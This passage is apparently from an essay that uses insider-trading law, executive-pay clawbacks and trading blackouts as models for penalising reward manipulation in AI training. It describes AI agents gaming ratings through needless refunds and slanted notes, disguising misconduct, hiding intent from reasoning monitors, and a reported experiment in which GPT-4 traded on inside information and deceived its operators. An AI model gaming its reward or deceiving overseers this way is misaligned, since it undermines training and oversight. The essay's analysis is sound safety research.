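Kaswell, writing in August 2020, argues that Section 16(b) catches the wrong people. It misses anyone who trades on an insider's tip and any insider who waits out the six months, but it applies to an officer who miscounts the months, gets bad legal advice or has never heard of the section. He doesn't think six months is still a short time to hold a share, as it may have been in 1934. Lawyers who sue on shareholders' behalf can collect fees from the recovery, and some defendants settle weak claims because fighting them costs more. Rule 10b-5 and the penalties Congress added in the 1980s already punish people who trade on inside information. If Congress won't repeal the section, Kaswell would have the SEC enforce it and send the money to the Treasury. *Section 16(B)* (2017), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that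 the recovery is a windfall for the company, unrelated to any damage it suffered.

The main replies are older than Kaswell's article. In a 1941 report that he quotes at length, the SEC argued that a law covering only trades that used inside information would defeat itself, because that use is so hard to prove. It compared insiders to trustees, who must hand over personal profits from dealing with trust property even if the beneficiaries lost nothing. Kaswell doubts that the SEC would make the argument about proof today, since identifying insider traders is now central to its enforcement work. That is a fair point, but we can learn little from the cases the SEC wins about the trades it suspects and cannot prove.

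Thel's reading would also weaken Kaswell's complaint that the section ignores people who trade on tips. If the section is aimed at manipulation, that omission matters less, since those people usually have no control over the company. The SEC still defends the automatic form. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Supports Right of Shareholder to Bring "Short-Swing Profit" Trading Claims*, it told an appeals court that requiring plaintiffs to show tangible or reputational harm would subvert what Congress intended. None of these replies is evidence that the section deters anyone. Establishing that would take data on how insiders trade.

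Some of the objections to an automatic rule don't apply to AI training. When a developer takes away reward, nobody else receives it, so there is no windfall, and no lawyers earn fees from the dispute. But the rule can still miss misconduct and penalize innocent conduct.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose misconduct brings a gain *g*, and the authorities detect and prove it with probability *p*. If the only consequence is disgorgement, the offender keeps *g* whenever they fail and is no worse off when they succeed:

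expected gain = (1 − p) × g

This is above zero unless detection is certain. With a gain of 100 and a 90 percent chance of being caught, misconduct is still worth 10 on average. To remove the incentive, the authorities have to add a penalty *f* large enough that

(1 − p) × g − p × f ≤ 0, or f ≥ g × (1 − p) ÷ p

For a gain of 100, the penalty must be at least about 11 if *p* is 0.9, and at least 400 if *p* is 0.2.

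O'Connor describes a similar problem with Rule 10b-5 before 1984, when an insider who was caught generally had to return the profit and little more. One study of insiders' trading reports found that two landmark rulings against insider trading had no detectable effect on how common it was. The legal scholar Robert Clark discounted that result because insiders at the time risked only having to return the profit, so he saw no reason to expect more deterrence. In 1984 Congress allowed civil penalties of up to three times the profit. By the formula above, a penalty of 3*g* on top of returning the profit is enough if *p* is at least one in four.

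The other way to deter misconduct is to raise *p*, and this is where an automatic rule helps. To impose a penalty for intentional misconduct, someone has to notice the conduct and then prove the intent:

p = chance of noticing the conduct × chance of proving what the rule requires

If an investigator notices 80 percent of cases but can prove intent in only a quarter of those, *p* is 0.2. If the rule requires proof only of the observable fact, the chance of proving a noticed case is close to 1, and *p* rises to about 0.8. The necessary penalty falls from 400 to 25. This works only for conduct that the rule covers. For an insider who waits out the six months, *p* under Section 16(b) is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter the trade.

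The calculation also has to include honest conduct. Suppose an automatic rule with a penalty of 25 wrongly catches 5 percent of honest attempts. Each honest attempt then loses 1.25 points on average, plus any reward it forfeits. An intent test with a penalty of 400 would do the same damage if it wrongly caught only about 0.3 percent of honest attempts. A rule triggered by crude facts therefore works better with a mild penalty. US law roughly follows this pattern. The automatic rule in Section 16(b) requires disgorgement, while prison is reserved for violations of Rule 10b-5 that prosecutors can prove were wilful. The fit is imperfect because courts calculate short-swing profit in a way that can make an insider pay more than she earned.

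AI training in effect reinforces whichever behavior scores higher on average. Suppose honest attempts score 50 and selective surveying scores 150. A check catches nine out of ten cases of selective surveying and cuts their score to 50. Selective surveying still averages 60, so training makes it more common. If the check cuts the score to 0 instead, the average falls to 15 and training makes selective surveying less common. Removing the whole reward goes further than disgorgement, because the agent also loses what it would have earned honestly.

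The attempt that escaped the check is still a problem because its score of 150 gives it a large positive advantage. If it escaped by luck, the averages above hold. If it escaped because the agent disguised what it was doing, training will reinforce the disguise, and *p* will fall as training continues.

### What intent could mean for a trained model

The benchmark-trading simulations raised the problem of manipulation that nobody asked for. Kolt cites a 2024 article by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin whose title calls AI systems "risky agents without intentions". If they are right, an investigator will not find a guilty state of mind in an AI agent. *Artificial Insider* observes that moral pressure, social pressure and the threat of punishment restrain human traders, but that AI systems are subject to none of these.

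A developer can use a working definition of intent without settling whether a model has a mind. Courts use definitions too. O'Connor quotes one under which "willfully" requires some realization by the defendant that the act was wrongful, and notes that recklessness is enough in a civil case. For an agent, a usable definition of intent is that it acted because doing so would raise its score, and would have acted differently if the action had not affected the score.

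The developer can test this, for example, by giving the agent the same complaints twice, once with the usual survey and once after telling it that no survey will follow. If needless refunds become rarer the second time, the survey was probably causing them. Zaman and colleagues varied the stated incentive in a similar way.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Earlier training may have made refunds more common because they raised ratings, and the agent may still give them out of habit when there is no survey. Someone looking for present intent would clear the agent, even though training had selected it for the conduct the developer wanted to prevent. An automatic rule covers the refunds whether they come from habit or intent.

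Stated reasoning is more direct evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in *BAITBENCH* most of the agents that took an improper shortcut showed awareness of the problem. *Artificial Insider* describes a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, worked as a trading agent. Under pressure, it traded on inside information and then deceived its operators about it. Concealment suggests some form of awareness, since an agent has little reason to hide a trade it treats as proper.

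Basing rewards on an agent's written reasoning could destroy its value as evidence of intent. Fox remarks that even a direct ban deters only conduct likely to leave a record from which a court can find a violation. The same would apply to a ban on intent in training. If the developer penalizes attempts whose written reasoning mentions the score, training will favour attempts whose reasoning doesn't mention it, including some that manipulate the score in the same way. It seems safer to keep the reasoning out of the reward and use it only for investigation.

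Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. A model computes large sets of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the model is, for example, being deceptive. A probe might expose an agent whose written reasoning looks innocent. But to train it, researchers need examples of manipulation that they already know to be deliberate, and they lack these for a case like refunds. The probe may also learn to recognize something that merely accompanies manipulation in the examples, such as mentions of a survey.

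All these methods take time. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may fail for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A training run can produce far more attempts than a team could investigate, so an intent test can't be the usual way to decide which attempts earn a reward.

Proving intent is worth the effort when cases are few and a mistake would do serious harm. Discarding one rating does little harm if the agent was innocent, but discarding a whole version of the model loses much more work, and whether the developer should do it depends partly on why the agent acted as it did. If the agent gives needless refunds out of habit, some further training on refunds may be enough. If it is working out what its raters respond to, it will probably find another method once refunds no longer raise its score.

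An intent test may also be the only option where no checkable fact separates good conduct from bad. Slanted case notes are one example, because the problem is usually what the agent left out. A developer could have someone compare a few dozen notes with the original messages, then rerun the cases after telling the agent that the supervisor will not read the notes. If the omissions that flatter the agent disappear, the developer has fairly good evidence that the agent made them to look good to the supervisor.

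## Taking back gains without proving intent

Since 1934, insiders have looked for trades that Section 16(b) misses, and courts have had to decide what counts as a purchase, a sale and a profit. A developer who wants to take back an agent's reward automatically would have to make similar decisions, and can learn from how the courts' decisions turned out.

### From a trade to a repayment

In 1934, Congress heard about two brothers who controlled a company by owning a little over 10 percent of it. They sold their shares for about $16 million just before the company voted to omit a dividend, then bought the same number back for about $7 million after the news came out. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reliance Electric Co. v. Emerson Electric Co.* (1972) retells the story from a Senate report. The brothers presumably had a say in the dividend decision, so they may have helped cause the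 event they traded on.

According to the Second Circuit's *Roth v. LAL Family Corp.; Roth v. Drahi* (2025), a plaintiff suing under Section 16(b) must prove only that an insider bought and sold substantively identical shares within a six-month period and profited from the two trades. Courts don't rely only on job titles to decide who is an insider, so someone who does an officer's work can count as an officer without holding the post.

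The facts come from the insiders themselves, because a companion provision, Section 16(a), requires them to report each trade publicly to the SEC, generally within two days. Since March 2026, directors and officers of foreign companies registered in the United States have also had to report their trades, but they remain exempt from returning short-swing profits, according to Orrick's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Implementing the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act* (2026). A developer could likewise start with reporting alone, by logging a suspicious action for a few months before attaching any consequence to it.

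Kaswell points out that the SEC cannot sue under Section 16(b). The right to sue belongs to the company, whose managers may be reluctant to sue a fellow insider, so any owner of the company's securities can ask it to sue. If the company has not sued within 60 days, the owner can sue in its name, up to two years after the insider made the profit.

Private lawyers do most of this work. *Insider Trading* (White, 2020) describes how they search the trade reports for profitable pairs of trades. When they find one, someone working with the lawyer buys a small stake in the company (one share is enough), and the lawyer writes to the company and the insider. The insider repays the profit to the company, which typically pays the lawyer between 10 and 50 percent of it. Few of these claims reach court because the insider has no real defence, so nobody knows how many there are. Rule 10b-5, which requires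 proof of intent, leads to about 50 SEC insider-trading actions and 30 class actions a year, and courts dismiss roughly half of the class actions.

### Lowest in, highest out

If an insider trades several times, someone has to decide which purchase goes with which sale. Suppose an insider makes these four trades within six months:

| Trade | Price per share | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 shares | $10 | −$1,000 |
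| Sells 100 shares | $12 | +$1,200 |
| Buys 100 shares | $15 | −$1,500 |
| Sells 100 shares | $11 | +$1,100 |
| Total | | −$200 |

Courts match the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price, then the next lowest with the next highest, and count only the pairs that show a profit. Matching the $10 purchase with the $12 sale gives a profit of $200. The other pair shows a loss of $400, but the Second Circuit held in *Adler v. Klawans* (1959) that an insider may not subtract losses from profits, so the insider owes the company $200 despite losing $200 overall.

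The method is meant to find the largest profit that any matching of trades could produce, so that an insider can't escape by choosing a convenient matching. Under this method, someone who often trades a volatile share will owe more than someone who rarely trades a stable one, even if both are guessing.

The method does not always find the largest profit, either. Chin (2024), in *Petition for rulemaking or guidance regarding calculation of short-swing profits*, explains that it does so when all the trades fall within a single six-month period but can fail over longer periods. Suppose an insider buys 100 shares in January at $11, sells 100 in March at $19, buys 100 in June at $10 and sells 100 in October at $18. The method matches the March sale with the June purchase, for a profit of $900. The January purchase and October sale are then too far apart to match. Matching January with March and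 June with October would give $800 for each pair, or $1,600 in total. Chin shows that in the worst case the method finds only half of the recoverable profit.

Chin is a law professor who used to teach computer science. He asked the SEC in June 2024 to endorse linear programming wherever the usual method may fall short. Linear programming is a standard technique for finding the best allocation within fixed limits. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of shares from purchase *i* matched with sale *j*, a computer looks for the values that maximize

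recoverable profit = Σ *x*ᵢⱼ × (price of sale *j* − price of purchase *i*)

It considers only pairs less than six months apart and can't match more shares than the insider bought or sold in each trade.

The error is sometimes trivial, and in one recent case it came to $394. But when the trading is complicated, people can get the calculation wrong. In *Gratz v. Claughton* (1951), which involved hundreds of trades over 21 months, the plaintiff accepted the defendant's calculation, which was more than $50,000 below what even the usual method would have produced. A federal court acknowledged in 2022 that the usual method is prone to error, but saw virtually no chance that courts would abandon it unless Congress or the SEC changed the rule.

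### Whether the rule changes behaviour

O'Connor complained in 1989 that no recent evidence showed whether insider-trading law deterred anyone. Researchers have since found three settings where they could look for an effect of Section 16(b).

Agrawal and Jaffe (1995), in *Does Section 16b Deter Insider Trading by Target Managers?*, studied managers whose companies were about to be taken over in a merger, which gave them a reason to buy shares before the announcement. An insider can normally keep a profit by waiting six months to sell, but a merger forces every shareholder of the target company to sell, so a purchase in the preceding six months can't escape the rule. The study covers 1941 to 1961, when the authorities enforced no other insider-trading law. Managers' purchases fell significantly before merger announcements, as expected if the rule deters insiders. Purchases before the mergers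 were completed fell only in the years up to 1955.

A manager who expects a merger can also profit by postponing a planned sale, and Section 16(b) doesn't apply to a sale that never happened. Yet managers' sales did not fall before the announcements. If they passed up this safe way to profit from the news, fear of repayment may not be the whole reason they bought fewer shares.

White studied what insiders do when the rule does not apply. Courts have long applied Section 16(b) to one class of shares at a time, so an insider at a company with two classes can buy class A shares, sell class B shares two months later and keep the profit. The two classes are close substitutes, with monthly returns correlated at about 0.85. White found 1,056 of these paired trades at 41 companies between 1996 and 2013.

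On average, the insiders beat the market by about 0.15 percentage points a day. Those who bought first gained about 11 to 14 percent more than expected over an average of 105 days. Those who sold first avoided a loss of 9 to 10 percent over 86 days. Research on ordinary insider trades usually finds an advantage of about 4 percent over a year. White concludes that Rule 10b-5 and the other protections can't by themselves limit insiders' short-term profits.

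These returns probably overstate the value of inside information. White could identify a pair only once the insider had completed it, so an insider who knew nothing special but sold after the price rose and held on after it fell would also appear to have done well. The profits were also typically tiny, with a median of less than $200 a pair. One company, Reading International, accounted for 432 of the trades, though White got similar results after leaving out the two largest contributors.

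The timing of the sales is better evidence. In 30 of the 323 pairs that began with a sale, the insider sold before a very disappointing earnings announcement and bought back after it. When White replaced the starting dates with those of other insider sales at the same companies, the count was almost never that high. Pairs that began with a purchase showed no such pattern around good news. Some insiders, though perhaps not most, therefore seem to have used what they knew.

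In *Perks or Peanuts?*, Cziraki and Gider (2017) studied 644,608 trades that 92,758 insiders reported between 1986 and 2013. They found that insiders were 104 percent more likely to complete a purchase and sale just after the six-month limit than just before it. The pairs completed just after the limit also earned more than twice as much in dollars.

A jump at exactly that point is hard to explain unless insiders know the rule and plan around it. Part of the difference in profit may have an innocent cause, because an insider who is losing money owes nothing and has no reason to wait. But insiders who completed a pair between 181 and 200 days also earned higher abnormal returns on their trades in general. The rule seems to delay the insiders who are best at trading their company's shares, and it isn't clear from this study how many trades it prevents altogether. Most insiders have little money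 at stake in any case, since the median insider's abnormal profit was $464 a year.

### Ways round the rule

A large shareholder who doesn't want to wait six months can split its sale instead, as the Supreme Court decided in *Reliance Electric*.

Emerson Electric bought 13.2 percent of Dodge Manufacturing in June 1967 at $63 a share, in a failed attempt to take it over. Section 16(b) applies to a large shareholder only if it owns more than 10 percent "both at the time of the purchase and sale". On its lawyer's advice, Emerson sold 37,000 shares in August at $68, which brought its holding down to 9.96 percent. Two weeks later it sold the rest at $69. Emerson had to give up its profit of about $185,000 on the August sale, but the Supreme Court let it keep the September profit. The dissent put the total profit at more than $900,000, so Emerson kept roughly four-fifths.

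Nobody doubted that Emerson had split the sale to avoid the rule. The trial court had treated the two sales as parts of one plan and ordered Emerson to repay everything. The Supreme Court disagreed, four to three, because the statute's words exempted the September sale. Justice Stewart added that if courts began to look for a plan, investors would stop leaving evidence of one. He thought Congress could close the gap better with an amendment that kept the rule mechanical.

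Justice Douglas, dissenting, called the result "a mutilation of the Act". He would have presumed that every sale within six months by someone who had owned more than 10 percent was tainted. The SEC proposed exempting only investors who had crossed the 10 percent line involuntarily, such as by inheritance. Either reading would have caught Emerson without inquiring into its motives. The gap came from how Congress had defined the facts that trigger the rule, and a better definition would have closed it while keeping the rule automatic.

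The two share classes in White's study create a similar gap. Courts look past a share's name and ask whether two securities are economically equivalent. But the Second Circuit held in *Gibbons v. Malone* that shares with different voting rights are distinct. An insider who cares only about the price can therefore trade one class in place of the other.

*Roth v. LAL Family* concerned insiders who could trade through the company they controlled. In November 2021 a Lauder family partnership sold 2 million shares of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder at $342.23 each. In the months around the sale, the company bought back nearly 7 million shares at lower prices. Andrew Roth, a shareholder, argued that the family had in effect made 23 percent of those purchases, in line with its financial interest in the company, and so owed about $56.7 million. He made the same argument about Patrick Drahi, the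 controlling shareholder of the telecoms company Altice USA, claiming $17.4 million.

The court rejected both claims. Under Delaware law, a share loses its vote and dividend as soon as the company buys it back, so the court found that the family had sold one kind of security and the company had acquired another. It also thought it odd for a company to collect money because of its own purchases, and refused to impose liability without fault where the law gave no clear warning. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the same theory in another of Roth's cases in June 2025.

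Roth had cited work by the law professor Jesse Fried, who argues that insiders have a strong incentive to trade indirectly by having the company buy and sell its own shares. But Fried agrees that Section 16(b) doesn't cover such indirect trading. Judge Calabresi, who joined only in the result, warned that people in control could make huge profits this way and left room for Congress or the SEC to write a clear rule. This gap is the most worrying one for outcome influence because it favours the insiders with the most control.

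The company's board can also exempt a trade by approving it in advance, under the SEC's Rule 16b-3. This protected Armistice Capital, an investment firm with two representatives on the board of the vaccine company Vaxart, according to Armistice's law firm, Akin. The board had approved Armistice's acquisition of Vaxart securities, and the Second Circuit held that the exemption applied even if the board had not known Armistice's precise legal status. Prior approval prevents some pointless liability, but its reliability depends on how independent the approvers are.

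Courts have applied the rule fairly consistently. They make the unlucky insider in the $200 example pay, and they let Emerson keep most of its profit. This makes the rule predictable, but only an amendment can fix it, and Congress has left the gap Emerson used open for more than 50 years. A developer, by contrast, can rewrite its rule before the next training run.

### Recovering executives' pay

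Recovering executives' bonuses is a closer parallel to an agent that influences its own score than recovering insiders' trading profits. A bonus often depends on the company's reported earnings, which the executive helps to produce, while an insider's profit depends on a market price.

The SEC adopted Rule 10D-1 in October 2022. It requires companies listed on US exchanges to have a policy, often called a clawback, for recovering executives' incentive pay after the company corrects its accounts. The policy applies whether the error came from fraud or an honest mistake, and whether or not the executive had anything to do with it. It covers pay from the three financial years before the company had to make the correction:

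amount recovered = pay received − pay due under the corrected accounts

If an executive's bonus is 1 percent of profit and the company corrects its reported profit from $100 million to $80 million, the executive returns $200,000. Smaller corrections count too, which makes it harder for a company to avoid recovery by calling an error minor.

An older law, Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, allowed the SEC to recover pay from chief executives and finance chiefs only if misconduct had led the company to correct its financial statements. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the SEC rarely used this power, probably because it had limited resources and misconduct was hard to prove.

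We know little so far about how well the automatic version is enforced. *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1* (Zischke and Sherman, 2025) describes 2025 as the first year in which boards might have to act on their new policies. Macy's recovered $600,000 that April after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses. Companies that correct their accounts are supposed to indicate whether they had to analyse executives' pay for recovery. A March 2026 analysis in the National Law Review found that about 72 percent of companies that corrected their accounts in 2025 had not flagged such an analysis, though only 28 percent had not in the last quarter.

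Many companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC required them, so researchers could study the effects. Chan and colleagues compared changes at 236 adopters with changes at 236 similar companies that had no clawback. They distinguished two ways managers can raise reported earnings. In *accruals management*, managers adjust accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. In *real transactions management*, they change what the company does, for example by cutting research that would have been profitable later.

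After companies adopted clawbacks, they managed earnings less through accruals and more through real transactions. Total earnings management did not fall and may have risen slightly. Among adopters that turned to real transactions, profitability and share returns improved at first, but the gains disappeared after three years. The shift occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and those whose large investors traded often, where managers face the most pressure to meet short-term targets.

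This is a shift from score tampering to outcome influence. A generous estimate of unpaid bills changes only the measured profit, while cancelling a research project raises this year's actual profit. An accounting correction can expose the estimate but not the cancelled project, because the cut in spending is recorded accurately. A clawback therefore makes tampering riskier but not influence. Cancelling the research may also do more damage than the tampering it replaced.

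The companies in the study chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from the others in ways that matching could not correct for. But the result is plausible. In an earlier survey that Chan and colleagues cite, most finance executives said they would cut spending on areas such as research or advertising to keep the accounts looking good, even if this hurt the company in the long term. Kyung, Marquardt and Lee (2019) and Kubick, Omer and Wiebe (2019) also report that managers took steps to preserve their pay after their companies adopted clawbacks.

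Theory suggests that a stronger clawback can create manipulation. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* models a manager who can distort an early report through either accounting or real transactions. Strengthening the clawback can make the manager switch methods, or start manipulating when it was not worthwhile under a weaker one. Chan and colleagues give a possible reason, from a 2005 model by Ewert and Wagenhofer. If earnings reports become more trustworthy, investors and boards give them more weight, so managers gain more by raising earnings in ways the new rule doesn't cover. The same thing could happen if a developer trusts an agent's rating more after adding a rule, and so relies on it more in training.

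A fall in the number of corrections is also ambiguous. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior*, an earlier paper by the same team, found that companies corrected their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. The accounts may have improved, but as Denis argued in 2012, managers may also have become reluctant to admit errors, since admitting one now costs them money.

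Newer evidence on the compulsory rule is more favourable. The Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper by Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger that used data from 2019 to 2024. It found that companies that had to adopt a clawback hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees than companies that already had one. They did not raise chief executives' pay or weaken its link to performance. Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025) found that shares of companies without clawbacks rose 0.6 percent more than expected when the SEC proposed the rule.

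Investors therefore seem to think the benefits outweigh the costs. Displacement could still be occurring, since a company can hire accountants and cut research in the same year. Accounting errors also take years to surface, so the rule's full effect on misreporting is not yet visible.

### What a reward-return rule has to specify

An AI version needs a trigger, a window, an amount and someone to look for cases. The table compares the two legal rules with a possible rule for the complaints agent's undeserved refunds. Its numbers are only illustrations.

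| | Section 16(b) | Rule 10D-1 | Complaints agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An insider profits from buying and selling the same security | The company has to correct its accounts | A customer who rates the agent received benefits worth more than $20 in total, and the courier and warehouse recorded no fault |
| Window | Less than six months between the trades, in either order | Pay from the previous three financial years | 14 days between benefit and rating, in either order |
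| Amount | The largest profit that any matching shows, ignoring losses | Pay received minus pay due under the corrected accounts | The rating minus the average from similar customers who received no benefit, counting shortfalls too |
| Who looks | The company, shareholders and their lawyers | The company | A program that reads payment and delivery records, and an auditor for everything else |

The trigger covers "benefits" because of the two share classes. If it covered only refunds, an agent could give vouchers or free express delivery instead. The $20 limit applies to the total, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting a $30 payment into two of $15, the way Emerson split its sale. The rule should also count benefits that the agent arranges through another agent or a human colleague, or it will have the same gap as the buyback cases. Faults have to come from the courier's and warehouse's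 records, because an agent that records them itself could invent one for each refund.

Any supervisor who can approve exceptions should see the customer's original messages. If the supervisor sees only the agent's summary, approval will depend on how well the agent writes summaries.

Section 16(b) covers trades in either order, and an AI rule should likewise apply whether the benefit comes before or after the rating. Otherwise the agent could promise a voucher to anyone who first gives it five stars. The length of the window is harder to choose. An agent can easily wait out a short window, while a long one catches more refunds that had nothing to do with the survey, which is the problem Fox's test addresses. A long window also delays when the developer can safely use the ratings in training.

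A developer can check the choice with Cziraki and Gider's method, by counting the benefits customers receive on each day before and after they answer the survey. If many benefits arrive on day 15, training has probably taught the agent to wait. Choosing the window's length at random for each customer, say between 10 and 20 days, would remove the fixed cutoff, though an agent could still learn to wait 21 days.

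Suppose similar customers who received nothing extra give an average rating of 3.8, and a customer with an undeserved refund gives 5. Following the logic of Rule 10D-1, the developer takes back 1.2, leaving the agent with 3.8. By the earlier deterrence arithmetic, taking back just the gain removes the incentive only if the program finds nearly every case. Detection that thorough is realistic for logged payments, but less so for favours the agent arranges elsewhere.

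Unlike the insider-trading rule, the developer should count losses as well as gains. Suppose refunds have no effect on ratings, and these customers' ratings are 3.3 or 4.3 with equal probability. If the developer takes back every excess over 3.8 and ignores every shortfall, it removes 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average, from an agent that gained nothing from the refunds. The agent would learn to avoid refunds, even when customers deserved them but nobody had recorded a fault. If the developer also counts shortfalls, the average adjustment is zero.

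**Who looks for cases.** A program can check the stated facts for every rating, so a developer needs no equivalent of the lawyers who search trade reports. The developer does need someone to look for conduct that the rule misses. Paying lawyers by results makes them thorough, but it also gives them a reason to try doubtful theories, such as the buyback argument that Roth brought in at least four cases. A second AI model rewarded for each case it reported would likewise have a reason to inflate its own score. The developer could reward it only for cases that a person confirms and penalize it for those the person rejects.

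People who report problems shouldn't be worse off for reporting them. If recording undeserved refunds makes the team that runs the complaints agent look worse, the team may record fewer of them, just as managers may put off correcting their company's accounts.

The auditor should also measure the total amount of manipulation. If Chan and colleagues had looked only at accruals, clawbacks would have seemed a clear success. A fall in the complaints agent's undeserved refunds means little unless the auditor also counts its pleas for five stars and the cases it should have escalated.

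## Blocking action or scoring during sensitive periods

Section 16(b) lets an insider trade and then takes away her profit, while a company blackout stops her from trading during the weeks when she is most likely to know something that investors don't. A developer could copy the blackout by stopping the agent from acting while a survey is under way, or by letting it act and ignoring the results from that period.

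### How a company blackout works

Most blackouts follow the earnings calendar. Executives can usually see how a quarter is going long before investors can, so the company stops insiders from trading shortly before the quarter ends and lets them resume once investors have had time to read the results. If the quarter ends on March 31, a company might close trading to insiders on March 15, publish its earnings before the market opens on Monday, April 26, and let insiders trade again on Tuesday, after about six weeks.

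Companies set their own blackout dates. Since 2024 they have had to file their insider-trading policies with their annual reports, so the policies can be compared. Goodwin's *Year Two of Filing Insider Trading Policies* (2026), a law firm's review of up to 25 policies in each of 18 groups of companies, found that 60 percent of large technology companies began the blackout about two weeks before the end of the quarter and 32 percent began it earlier. When quarterly results came out on a Monday morning, 68 percent of large technology companies let insiders trade on Tuesday, but only 16 percent of small banks did. Blackouts applied to every employee at 64 percent of the large technology companies, 22 percent of the large banks and none of the large healthcare companies. These percentages are rough because each group is so small.

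Another law firm's review, Gibson Dunn's *Survey of S&P 100 Insider Trading Policies in Year One* (2025), covers a stock index of 100 very large US companies. It found that 95 percent of the policies let the company impose a special blackout when needed, for instance during merger talks. About 98 percent also require certain insiders, always including directors and senior officers, to get approval before each trade, often from the general counsel, the company's top lawyer.

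Companies choose to impose blackouts, which US law doesn't require. Honigsberg and Jackson explain that they do so because a fixed rule is easier to apply than the unsettled law on insider trading. Companies also want to protect their reputations and avoid liability for their employees' trades. Strict blackouts have drawbacks, as Section 16(b) does. *Determinants of Insider Trading Windows* (Guay, Kim and Tsui, 2023) points out that executives who can rarely sell may refuse to be paid in shares or may leave the company.

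### What blackouts change

Early evidence was encouraging. *Corporate policies restricting trading by insiders* (Bettis, Coles and Lemmon, 2000) found that over 92 percent of the companies in its sample had such a policy and 78 percent had blackouts. Insiders bought and sold less during the blackouts. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, was also about 0.02 percentage points narrower. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so they seem to have been slightly less worried about this during blackouts. The trades insiders did make during blackouts were modestly less profitable than their permitted trades.

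Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, found the opposite in later data. They studied companies whose policies they could read, at a time when few companies published them. The restricted periods lasted 48 days on average, and about 24 percent of insiders' trades fell inside them. Some of those trades may have been legitimate, because companies often let preset trading plans run through a restricted period. But trades inside the restricted periods earned a risk-adjusted 0.06 percent a day, compared with 0.02 percent for trades outside them.

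Where the policy required the general counsel's approval, trades inside the restricted periods earned −0.01 percent a day, which was 0.07 percentage points lower than where it did not. Over the 180 days after a trade, that difference adds up to 12.6 percentage points.

Companies that require approval might have less private information for insiders to exploit, or more scrupulous executives. Jagolinzer and colleagues matched companies on how much insiders stood to gain from private information, and approval still went with lower profits. Insiders at the companies that required approval had also not earned less in earlier periods, which counts against the idea that they were more scrupulous. Jagolinzer and colleagues could reproduce the result of Bettis and colleagues with data from the 1990s, so something seems to have changed over time. They suggest that newer regulations may have had an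 unintended effect.

Lee, Lemmon and colleagues (2014) also concluded that insiders at companies with trading restrictions still exploit what they know, in ways that keep their legal risk low (*Do voluntary corporate restrictions on insider trading eliminate informed insider trading*).

Guay and colleagues estimated when companies open and close trading to insiders, using 234,200 insider trades between 2012 and 2020 and leaving out trades identified as part of a preset plan. At the median company, trading opened three days after the earnings report and closed 17 to 22 days before the end of the quarter, depending on how many of the latest trades the researchers set aside as exceptions. Insiders earned more on their late trades at companies that kept trading open unusually late, given their size, industry and other characteristics. The researchers found no such difference at companies that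 opened trading unusually early.

This method infers the rule from the trades, so it can't measure how often insiders break the rule. A board that is lax about dates may also be lax about other things that raise insiders' profits. Now that the policies are public, researchers no longer have to guess the dates and should be able to run better tests. The law firms' surveys describe what the policies contain, but nobody appears to have published a study of how insiders trade under them.

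### Moving the news or trading elsewhere

A blackout leaves the drug-company executive free to choose when to announce the failed trial. She can leave it out of the earnings report, sell her shares when trading reopens, and then announce the failure on Thursday. This would violate Rule 10b-5 but not the quarterly blackout. A special blackout would stop her only if the person who imposes it knew about the trial.

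She can also profit by timing the release of news, without choosing when to trade. If the company grants her share options on a fixed date at that day's share price, she gains if the price is low that day. She therefore has an incentive to release bad news just before the grant and hold good news until afterwards.

Insiders can also trade in a related company. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company that was about to accept a takeover. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look* describes evidence that he bought call options on Incyte, another drug company, seven minutes after an email confirmed the deal. Call options gain value when the share price rises. Incyte's shares went up when Medivation announced its takeover, and he sold at a profit. Lawyers call this *shadow trading*, and a blackout on Medivation's own shares would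 not have prevented it.

The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021 under Rule 10b-5, so it had to prove scienter. A jury found him liable in April 2024. In September the judge denied him a new trial and ordered him to pay a $321,000 penalty, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The penalty was three times his profit, so he made about $107,000.

Panuwat's appeal depends largely on the wording of Medivation's policy. The policy restricted trading in "another publicly traded company", followed by the word "including" and a list of collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that it doesn't cover Incyte, because the two companies made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge read the list as a set of examples.

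At the Ninth Circuit hearing on June 11, 2026, one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a stretch, while another doubted that evidence about how the company drafted it would have helped Panuwat, according to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Akin expects him to win a new trial at most. As of December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow-trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

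The case gives companies a reason to keep their trading policies narrow. Goodwin notes that a broader policy can widen the duties of a company's insiders and expose them to more claims. Of the hundreds of policies Goodwin reviewed, fewer than 20 percent expressly covered shadow trading, and only one mentioned prediction markets, where an insider can profit without trading shares. A developer has no such reason to keep its rules narrow, but will face the same difficulty in deciding which channels are related.

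### Blocking the agent's actions

In the first AI version, the agent may not use a channel while the developer is taking a score from it. For example, if the shop surveys customers in the last week of every four, the developer could switch off the complaints agent's power to give refunds that week.

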